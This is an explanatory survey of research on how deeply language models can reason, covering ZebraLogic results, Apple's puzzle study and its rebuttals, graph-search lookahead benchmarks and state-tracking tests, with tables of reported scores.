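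In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The largest disk can therefore move only when all the others are stacked on the spare peg. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. A solver who knows this procedure never has to search for the next move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

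### Zebra puzzles from Llama to o1

The ZebraLogic test has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of the 25 grid sizes from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6, and the puzzles average about ten clues each. Lin and colleagues showed each model one solved example and counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of possible arrangements.

| Model | Small: under 10³ | Medium: 10³ to 10⁶ | Large: 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Extra large: over 10¹⁰ | All |
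|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| o1-mini | 87.5 | 76.8 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 59.7 |
| o1-preview | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
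| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |

The biggest gap is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best non-reasoning model, and the reasoning models. Sonnet solved 29 percent of the medium puzzles, while o1-preview solved 88 percent. The version of Sonnet tested came out about a month after o1-preview, so a later release date cannot explain o1-preview's higher score.

At an accuracy threshold of 80 percent, the best non-reasoning models were reliable only on small puzzles, which have up to a thousand possible arrangements. o1-preview, R1 and o1 were also reliable on medium puzzles, which have up to a million. Ten yes-or-no decisions are enough to pick out one arrangement from a thousand, and twenty are enough for a million, so by that measure the reasoning models handled puzzles about twice as large.

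The difference between o1 and R1 is less certain. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and reported the best result. If they took the best of three complete runs, this added at most a few points to o1's score. If they counted a puzzle as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded, it could have added much more. A model with a 17 percent chance of solving each puzzle on each independent attempt would solve about 43 percent of puzzles at least once in three attempts, which is close to o1's score on the largest grids.

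### More parameters, more attempts or longer reasoning

The largest of the three Llama models has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and solved twice as many small puzzles. On medium puzzles, the largest scored 22.5 percent and the smallest scored under 1 percent. On large puzzles, the 70B and 405B models each solved just 3 out of 200.

Lin and colleagues conclude that extra parameters help only when a puzzle has fewer than about a million arrangements. The results fit that conclusion, but with scores this close to zero, an improvement could also go unnoticed. If the chance of solving a large puzzle rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, the change would barely be detectable in a test with 200 puzzles. The table does show that a larger network extended the range of solvable puzzles, though by much less than the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

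The researchers also gave GPT-4o more attempts at each puzzle and tried several ways of choosing between its answers. The next table shows the percentage of puzzles it solved.

| Method | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |
| One attempt, then a request to check it | 82.2 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 33.0 |
| 32 attempts, a second model picks one | 77.8 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 0 | 33.9 |
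| 32 attempts, majority vote | 84.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| 128 attempts, credit if any is right | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 69.1 |

GPT-4o found the right grid at least once for 93 percent of medium puzzles, which is more than o1-preview solved. Luck explains little of this, since even the smallest medium puzzle has 1,296 arrangements. (It matters more for small puzzles, because 128 random guesses would include the right answer to a 3 × 3 puzzle about 45 percent of the time.) But someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is right, so they can't get the scores in the last row of the table. Majority voting recovered only a small part of the gain, and going from 32 votes to 128 did not help. Asking GPT-4o to check its answer a second time lowered its overall score to 32.1 percent.

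Longer reasoning made a much bigger difference. On average, o1-preview produced about 5,350 hidden thinking tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens of reasoning. o1-preview's reasoning grew longer with the puzzle's conflict count, the number of times the Z3 solver has to backtrack. It used roughly 400 thinking tokens per conflict up to about 20 conflicts, but its token use levelled off above 30 conflicts, although the puzzles kept getting harder. It also tended to use more tokens on the puzzles it got wrong.

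On large grids, o1's visible explanations were often incomplete, even when its answers were right. In one, it ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for a person and concluded that he lived in house 3, without mentioning house 2. OpenAI hides the full reasoning, so readers can't tell whether o1 guessed or had ruled out house 2 earlier.

### Apple's four puzzles

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning training. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made a closer comparison by testing pairs of models built on the same network. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

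They used four puzzles. Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides, are described above. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. They took 25 samples at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

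On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models were clearly ahead, even when the non-thinking models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts and got credit if any attempt succeeded. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored zero. The table shows roughly where the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed.

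| Puzzle | Fewest moves needed | Size at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World, n blocks | roughly proportional to n | by 30 blocks |

Accuracy sometimes declined gradually. R1 solved 18.2 percent of its attempts at 8 disks before reaching zero at 9, and in Blocks World it had already fallen to 44.1 percent at 4 blocks. Neither figure is a whole number of successes out of 25, probably because Shojaee and colleagues discarded replies that did not follow the requested format, so the number of attempts behind each score varies.

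The most surprising result is that the reasoning models used fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most runs were far below the token limit. Before that point, they had used more as the puzzles grew. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic limit on how far such models can extend their reasoning. On ZebraLogic, o1-preview's use of thinking tokens also levelled off on hard puzzles, but it did not fall.

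On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early in its written thinking, then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached the correct one late. Past the point where its accuracy collapsed, its thinking contained no correct solution, and it often stuck with an early wrong one.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. They conclude that the models struggle both to find the steps and to carry them out. That conclusion is fair for Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt gave the full procedure. For Checker Jumping, the method was to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends. A model following it still had to do all the searching, so that result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out a known solution.

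### The rebuttal and its status

The study attracted wide press coverage and a quick reply. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. Within days, Kellogg (2025) quoted a post in which Lawsen said he had intended the paper as "obvious satire". The Decoder reports that he called it a joke filled with errors and was surprised by how quickly it spread.

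Later researchers still cited the comment as a serious defence of the models, and Shojaee and colleagues answered similar criticisms in a November 2025 version of their study. The comment's origin is a good reason to check its claims, but at least one of them was correct.

### Were the answers too long to write?

The first objection is that models ran out of room. Lawsen estimates that each move in a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens. For 15 disks, the list of moves alone would then need

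$$(2^{15} - 1) \times 10 = 327{,}670 \text{ tokens}$$

This is about five times the 64,000-token limit, so no model could have passed, however well it reasoned. The largest puzzle that fits has 12 disks and takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point and removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

But the models were already failing at 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. The revised comment acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that most solutions went wrong much sooner. The first error typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves with 10 disks, and after about 40 or 50 of the 255 with 8 disks. If a model had only been abbreviating, its list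 would have been incomplete but correct.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded in a small number of trials, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. This is good evidence that the models know the recipe, but it doesn't show that they could apply it 32,767 times without a mistake, which is what the original test measured. Writing such a program is also a standard textbook exercise.

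Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently failed at Tower of Hanoi from about 8 disks even when asked for only a few moves at a time, which suggests that the length of the answer is not the main problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on puzzles of 3 to 10 disks, with ten trials at each size. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for the next few moves. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They struggled from 4 disks, usually because they made legal moves that kept returning to earlier positions.

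These results are evidence against the explanation that the failures come from a limit on the length of a single reply. The failures could still come from small errors accumulating, because the stages add up to the same 255 moves and a mistake in any stage ruins the solution.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on Tower of Hanoi. The models made one move at a time through a program that kept track of the disks, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so they could not fail by losing track of a disk. Yet they did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and failed on smaller puzzles. They kept returning to earlier positions. When they did so at 8 disks, they repeated the same next moves about 40 percent of the time.

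Su and colleagues suggest that models asked for a complete solution can rely on a sequence memorised from training data. Memory helps less when a model has to choose a single move partway through the puzzle, because it must work out where it is in the sequence. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited because they tested only two models on one puzzle, without repeated trials.

Su and colleagues also provide some accidental evidence about output length. They repeated a formula from the first version of Lawsen's comment, which assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, so that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. The formula implies about 325,000 tokens for 8 disks, but no run reached the 30,000-token limit they set.

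### River crossings that have no solution

The second objection was right. Shojaee and colleagues had originally tested River Crossing with 6 or more pairs and a boat for three people. Those puzzles have no solution, so every model was bound to score zero on them. The November version leaves these puzzles out. The researchers argue that their conclusion still holds because most of their models failed at 3 pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

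Not every reasoning model of 2025 fails this way. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, the kind used in the 3-pair puzzle. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take about 200 crossings. It did worst with 5 pairs and a three-person boat.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-seat boat allows a simple, repetitive solution. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these two crossings repeat until everyone is over. Actors always stay with their own agents, so the safety rule can't be broken. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and requires no planning beyond the first few. The method doesn't work with three seats, because two pairs don't fit in the boat. Shojaee and colleagues similarly say that a four-person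 boat changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it a poor test of planning.

These results show that size can be a poor predictor of difficulty. Gemini did worse on the puzzle with 5 pairs than on the one with 100 because the smaller puzzle had fewer solutions and required more careful choices.

### Random errors over many moves

Another objection is that a long enough list will contain a mistake even if the model rarely makes one. A model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Lawsen gives the example of a 10,000-token answer. If each token is right with probability 0.9999, the whole answer is right about 37 percent of the time.

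To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and on slightly smaller puzzles, so unlucky draws are not the main cause. R1 failed at 8 disks in Tower of Hanoi, where it had sometimes succeeded with random sampling, and at 4 blocks in Blocks World.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because each size of Tower of Hanoi has a single starting position, and a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Repeated failures at 8 disks therefore amount to one failed attempt. The experiment also tests only one source of error, random sampling. If the most probable token is sometimes wrong, mistakes will still accumulate over a long solution.

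A constant error rate could produce much of the apparent collapse. If errors are independent, R1's 18.2 percent at 8 disks implies an accuracy of about 99.3 percent per move. At that rate, it would solve 81 percent of puzzles with 5 disks, 66 percent with 6, 43 percent with 7 and 3 percent with 9. With 25 attempts at 9 disks, it would have a 43 percent chance of failing every time. The fall from 18 percent to zero doesn't need a special explanation, because the ninth disk doubles the number of moves.

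A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on a 10-disk puzzle but fewer than 50 on a 12-disk one. If this difference is not just chance, the error rate rises with the size of the puzzle, as Zhao found for long calculations. A constant rate also doesn't explain why models produce less reasoning as the puzzles get harder.

### What a move measures

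The last objection is that the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty. Lawsen points out that each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas in Blocks World the solver has many options at each step. A good Blocks World solution is easy to find, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. According to the comment, the original prompt required the shortest sequence of moves, even though the simulator accepted any legal solution. A model that followed the prompt would have been attempting a much harder problem than the one being scored. The prompt in the November version requires only a sequence of moves.

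Shojaee and colleagues largely agree that move counts can't be compared between puzzles. The models they tested solved some Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves more than half the time but failed other puzzles of 10 to 25 moves. They suspect the failures come from gaps in the training data rather than the number of options, because an 11-move River Crossing has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. But that comparison only matters for a solver that searches, and a solver that follows the standard Tower of Hanoi procedure doesn't need to.

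Zebra puzzles are therefore more informative than Tower of Hanoi for measuring reliable depth. Their answers are short, so neither the token limit nor copying a long list can explain the fall in accuracy. Tower of Hanoi mainly measures how long a model can apply a known rule without a mistake, and its move count overstates the depth of inference it requires.

### Nine puzzles in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for six reasoning models on nine puzzles. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than the models in the Apple study but older than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable families. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty, and a program checked the answers. The table summarises the results for six of the puzzles.

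| Puzzle | Levels that all six models solved | Results on other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1 and 2 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
| Water Jug (measuring an exact volume with two jugs) | 1 to 3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4; none solved level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 1 and 2 | GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6; most others failed from level 3 |
| River Crossing | not all solved level 2 | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate throughout |
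| Rubik's Cube | 1 to 3 | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | none | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved level 1 |

GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of the problems overall and Gemini 3 Pro just over 70 percent, but the best model varied from puzzle to puzzle. A model's success on one puzzle was a poor predictor of its success on another. For example, GPT-5 Pro handled the hardest satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, but failed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that DeepSeek V3.2 solved.

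Some of these differences may have little to do with reasoning. The input for the Rubik's Cube task is the list of turns that scrambled the cube, so a model can solve it by undoing those turns in reverse order. Sudoku grids are given as a string of 81 characters, which makes it harder to see which cells share a column or a block. Utsho and colleagues report Tower of Hanoi results by level rather than by number of disks, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 Pro got past the 8 disks at which models in the Apple study began to fail.

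They describe a sudden collapse in most puzzles, with the steepest overall drop between levels 3 and 4. But they define the collapse point as the place where accuracy falls fastest, and even a gentle decline has such a place. They also record only a pass or fail for each model at each level, so a model whose accuracy declined gradually could still appear to go from complete success to complete failure in one step.

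## How far ahead can models search in a graph?

Making a puzzle larger usually adds steps to its solution and more possible wrong turns. Researchers can control these two factors separately in graph problems. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way, and a typical task is to find a path from a start node to a goal node.

### Proofs as paths

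Finding such a path is the same problem as building a proof from if-then rules that each have one condition. Each statement, such as "Ines is quiet", is a node, and each rule, such as "anyone who is quiet is patient", is an edge from one statement to another. The known fact is the start, the statement to be proved is the goal, and a path from start to goal is a proof. A single edge can't represent a rule with several conditions, such as "anyone who is patient and tall is careful", because an edge starts from only one statement.

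A long proof can begin with an easy choice. Suppose these are all the rules:

quiet → patient → careful → trusted → busy → tired

Proving that Ines is tired takes five steps, but a solver asked only for the first step has nothing to search, because just one rule applies to "quiet". Now suppose the goal is "trusted" and the rules are:

quiet → patient → trusted
quiet → shy → lonely

This proof has only two steps, but the solver has to choose between two rules at the start.

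Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, measure the difficulty of this choice by its lookahead. Lookahead is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to know which next step leads to the goal, where each round goes one edge further along every branch. In the first example the lookahead is 1, even though the path has five steps. In the second it is 2, because the first round reaches "patient" and "shy", which doesn't settle the choice, and the second reaches "trusted" through "patient". If both branches were ten rules long, the lookahead would be 10. It can never exceed the length of the path.

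Lookahead describes search that starts from the facts. Here too, a solver can avoid the wrong branch by working backward from the goal, so a problem with a large lookahead doesn't always need much trial and error.

### Near-perfect scores on shallow graphs

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents NLGraph, a benchmark that includes a test of whether two nodes are connected. Its hard graphs have 26 to 35 nodes, and half of the pairs are connected. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a later version of the InstructGPT model that struggled with five-step proofs. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hard graphs to test newer models, but requires them to write out a path.

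| Model | Task | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, question only | say whether a path exists | 63 |
| text-davinci-003, examples with written reasoning | say whether a path exists | 77 |
| text-davinci-003, the same with a majority vote of five | say whether a path exists | 83 |
| GPT-4o | write the path | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | write the path | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | write the path | 96 |
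| o3-mini | write the path | 99 |

Because the task changed, comparing raw scores understates the progress. Text-davinci-003 could get half the answers right by guessing, so its best score of 83 percent falls to 66 percent after correcting for guessing. The newer models could gain little from guessing, but they also never had to establish that no path existed.

These graphs are too shallow to reveal much about depth. For a random graph with N nodes, where each possible edge is present with probability p, the average path length is roughly

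$$\frac{\ln N - \gamma}{\ln(pN)} + \frac{1}{2}$$

where γ is about 0.577. In the hard set, N is at least 26 and p at least 0.3, which gives an average of at most about 1.8 edges. Lookahead can't exceed path length, so its average is below 2 as well. A score of 99 percent therefore shows that o3-mini can find one or two relevant edges in a list of a hundred or more.

The older model's accuracy fell by more than 40 percent when Wang and colleagues arranged the nodes in chains or in densely connected groups. They suspect that the model judged whether two nodes were connected partly by how often the text mentioned each one. That cue fails on a chain, where two nodes can be connected even though the text mentions each only once or twice.

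### The Deep Reasoning Dataset

Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset to test much greater lookaheads, from 2 to 800. Each graph has one path to the goal and 1, 3, 7 or 15 false branches of about the same length, plus some extra nodes. The dataset has ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and number of branches.

Every graph appears in two versions. The symbolic version lists edges as pairs of numbers, and the model has to give the whole path. In the natural-language version, each edge is a sentence about a named person, with invented words such as "zdedoa" for the properties, and the model has to give only the next step of the proof. The researchers also made unbranched chains of up to 1,536 nodes, which have a lookahead of 1 whatever their length.

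| Version | Answer required | Where the reasoning models' accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, branched | whole path | lookahead of about 100 to 200, sooner with more branches |
| Natural language, branched | next step | lookahead of about 16 to 32 |
| Symbolic chain, edges shuffled | whole path | well beyond the limit for two branches |
| Symbolic chain, edges in order | whole path | almost no errors |

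GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 failed at smaller lookaheads than R1 and o3-mini did in both branched versions. The researchers could afford to test the full o3 model at only a few settings. At symbolic lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved 10 percent of the problems with two branches and none of those with more than two. These figures are rough because each setting had only ten problems. By the Wilson interval, a model that fails all ten could still have a true accuracy of up to 28 percent.

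R1 and V3 share the same underlying network, so R1's greater range is good evidence that reasoning training helps. The size of the gap is less certain because V3 often hit its token limit, while R1 rarely did and even wrote less on the hardest graphs. The instructions also told every model to begin its answer to a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no". R1 can reason before it answers, but a non-reasoning model that follows this instruction must answer before tracing a path.

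Models failed earlier in natural language, even though naming one step should be easier than writing a whole path. The two versions contain the same graphs, so the cause must be the wording, the length of the text or the way models respond to the question. Some models also guessed. GPT-4o, which answered in fewer than ten tokens on average, kept the highest accuracy at large lookaheads only because a guess is right half the time with two branches and a quarter of the time with four.

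The chains help separate search from other causes of error. Models failed on long shuffled chains even though these require no choices. Putting the edges in order almost eliminated the errors, so writing a long path was not the difficulty either. That leaves the difficulty of finding the right edge in a shuffled list hundreds of times in a row. A model that found each edge with 99.5 percent accuracy would complete only half of the paths with 138 edges. R1's reasoning fits this explanation, since its most common mistake was overlooking an edge in the list.

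Errors on graphs with more branches may come from the extra search required or simply from the difficulty of finding each edge in a longer list. The path is as long as the lookahead, while the number of edges grows with both the lookahead and the number of branches. At a lookahead of 100, a graph with two branches has at least 200 edges and one with sixteen has at least 1,600.

### How deep are real graphs and proofs?

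Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured lookahead in real data, including knowledge graphs, citation networks and biological networks. Most pairs of nodes need little search. In both a large graph drawn from Wikidata and a combined set of 24 other graphs, 99% of pairs need a lookahead of 100 or less. However, one question about asteroids would require following 177 links in Wikidata.

Mathematical proofs appear to be closer to the models' limits. In NaturalProofs, a collection of human-written proofs, half have more than about 16 lines and a quarter have more than about 32. Reasoning models failed at lookaheads of these sizes in natural language. But a line of a proof is not equivalent to a round of search, and some lines contain several deductions.

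The researchers therefore also changed one detail in real proofs, such as a plus sign to a minus, and asked models to find the faulty line. Accuracy dropped sharply in long proofs. It also dropped in the unaltered proofs, where the correct answer was "no error", so some of the decline probably comes from flaws in the data or false alarms.

### Citation graphs and the models of 2026

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested newer models on citations between real papers. The model reads about 100,000 words of reference lists and unrelated text, then must pick which of four papers is connected to a starting paper. A path can follow a citation in either direction. The next table shows accuracy by the number of papers on the path, including both ends, so 16 papers means 15 links. Guessing would score 25 percent.

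| Model | 4 papers | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 100 | 86 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 92 | 90 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 97 | 74 | 76 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 74 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 66 | 59 | 46 |

With a threshold of 80 percent after correction for guessing (85 percent before correction), the first three models are reliable up to 16 papers and the others only up to 4. Each score is based on 26 to 38 questions, so GPT-5.6 Sol's result at 16 papers could easily have fallen on the other side of the threshold.

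The same models do worse when they can answer that no path exists. When asked whether two papers were connected, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered "yes" for 93 percent of connected pairs with 8 papers on the path, 15 percent with 16 and 5 percent with 32. It was right about every unconnected pair, but at the larger depths this was because it answered "no" to almost everything. No model passes the equivalent threshold on these questions with 16 papers on the path.

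Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, "none of these", which was never correct. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68 to 14 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing, and it wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97 percent. The weaker models seem to stop searching when they can answer "none of these", so their original scores partly reflect the absence of that option.

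These results don't show that the models search less far than o3-mini did in 2025. Each link in a citation graph is a title somewhere in a very long text rather than a pair of numbers, and Tran and Saparov ran the main tests at low reasoning effort. But when they retested three models at high effort, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly improved, from 38 to 48 percent across all tasks.

Scores on Graphwalks, a test in which models carry out breadth-first searches in long texts, suggest progress. AI Stats' *graphwalks bfs lt 128k* lists 77 percent for o3 and 93 percent for GPT-5.4. It gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how much further GPT-5.4 can search.

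Reasoning models can also sometimes outperform conventional search programs. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes a model that still found near-optimal plans for Blocksworld, and for an equivalent graph problem, at sizes where two kinds of classical planner failed. The underlying graphs have separate arms, and the model inferred that it had to go through each one. This regular structure may have removed the need for much of the search, as the four-seat boat did in River Crossing.

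### Searching without writing

A model that writes out its reasoning can try a branch and go back if it fails. But it still chooses each written step in one pass through its layers, and it would choose fewer wrong branches if it could search ahead within that pass. Saparov and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to do this by training very small ones, with six layers, to name the next node on the path without writing anything first.

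How far ahead a model could search depended on the problems it was trained on. Ordinary random graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a model trained on them did poorly even at 5. Another model, trained equally often on each lookahead from 1 to 20, became almost perfect at all of them. A third, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing greater.

The researchers traced the calculations inside the trained models and found that the models search from every node at once. Each node's position in the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer joins overlapping sets, so if node 3 is reachable from node 1 and node 5 from node 3, the model records that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The sets can double in size at every layer, so this is the same shortcut as merging neighbouring rules.

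Larger graphs were much harder to learn to search, and adding parameters did not reliably help. Training a model to write out a search that backtracks from dead ends made the task easier to learn, but the model still struggled as the graphs grew.

A later experiment changes the conclusion about size. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, models started with small lookaheads and moved to larger ones only after reaching 98 percent accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model, scored 98 percent on problems with lookaheads up to 256 without writing out any intermediate steps. When it was trained on the full range from the start, it stayed at about 45 percent, close to the accuracy of guessing between two branches.

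With the same amount of computation, Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters reached lookaheads of 9, 44, 58 and 94. Progress slowed for all four, and fitted curves put the limits of the three larger models at 51, 82 and 235. The 235 figure is an extrapolation, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model had only reached 133. Size is not the only factor, because Qwen3-0.6B went further than any of the Pythia models.

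A lookahead of 256 is far beyond R1's limit in natural language, but R1 had not trained on problems from the same generator. The skill carried over only partly to other tests. After similar training up to a lookahead of 48, Qwen3-1.7B scored 57 percent on an extended version of PrOntoQA, versus 52 percent for a copy trained without the gradual increase in lookahead.

Discovering a search method is much harder for models when they have no easy problems to start from. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it only the correct first step. Each graph was a star with equally long branches leading out from the start. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, reached seven from examples in the prompt with its reasoning turned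 off.

These limits are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches. They also partly reflect how hard it is to find a method, not just to use it. Models trained on five-step graphs could solve some with up to eight steps, although models learned nothing when trained directly on six, seven or eight steps.

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backward from the goal, the models learned to solve graphs with a lookahead of 20, the largest tested, in 20 training updates. In a star graph, only one edge leads into each node on that path, so a model writing it backward never has to choose between edges.

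## For how many steps can models keep track of a changing state?

A state-tracking test describes a starting situation and a list of changes in order, and the model has to apply the changes and report the result. The model doesn't have to choose its next step, as it does when deciding which edge to follow in a branching graph.

The simplest changing state to track is a running total. Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, and a model has to add the three values to a total that starts at 0. The total becomes 88, then 57, then −7. The state can also be the locations of objects. Suppose box A holds a red ball, B a blue one and C a green one. The contents of A and B are swapped, then those of B and C, then those of A and B again. The red ball moves to B, then to C, and stays there.

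Each step is a small deduction, because the new state must follow from the old state and the instruction. The order of the steps matters in only one of the two examples. The three numbers add up to −7 in any order, but the red ball would end in A if the swap of B and C came first.

### Boxes and their contents

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes an early test in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then 1 to 12 operations that change them. A model can answer a question about an untouched box by copying the opening description, so results need to be split by how many operations affect the box being asked about. Of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, only GPT-3.5 models, which had trained on code as well as text, could track the changes without fine-tuning. Additional training on code also improved tracking in other models.

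Accuracy on such tests falls unevenly as more operations affect a box. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B fell from 91.5 percent on the boxes with the fewest operations to 55 percent on those with the most, with a partial recovery in between. CodeLlama 13B fell from 20 to 8 percent, but many of its errors came from failing to answer "nothing" for an empty box, so its low scores only partly reflect failures to track objects.

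Juran and colleagues found that later operations in box tests often make earlier ones irrelevant, so these tests are a weak guide to depth. Ordinary stories are too easy for large models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with 410 million parameters match people at tracking entities in narratives, and that added complexity no longer lowers the accuracy of recent models with 70 billion parameters.

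### The dictionary-and-sum task

Sinha and colleagues built a test that can run to any length. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Their prompt supplies the plan and the knowledge needed, so a model can fail only in execution.

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. The model then receives a list of words, which serves as the plan, and has to look up each word's value and add it to a running total. Each model's limit is the longest list it can sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time in a single reply.

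| Model | Longest list at 80 percent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | at most 6 words |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

R1 has the same underlying network as V3 but handled lists more than 15 times as long. The gap in list length between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is similar, but their accuracy per step differs only slightly. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 words and Gemini about one per 540.

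The limits are approximate, because each leading model received only 20 to 50 lists. If a model sums 16 of 20 lists correctly, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its accuracy is 58 to 92 percent. Chance could therefore explain the order of Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but it is less likely to explain GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude.

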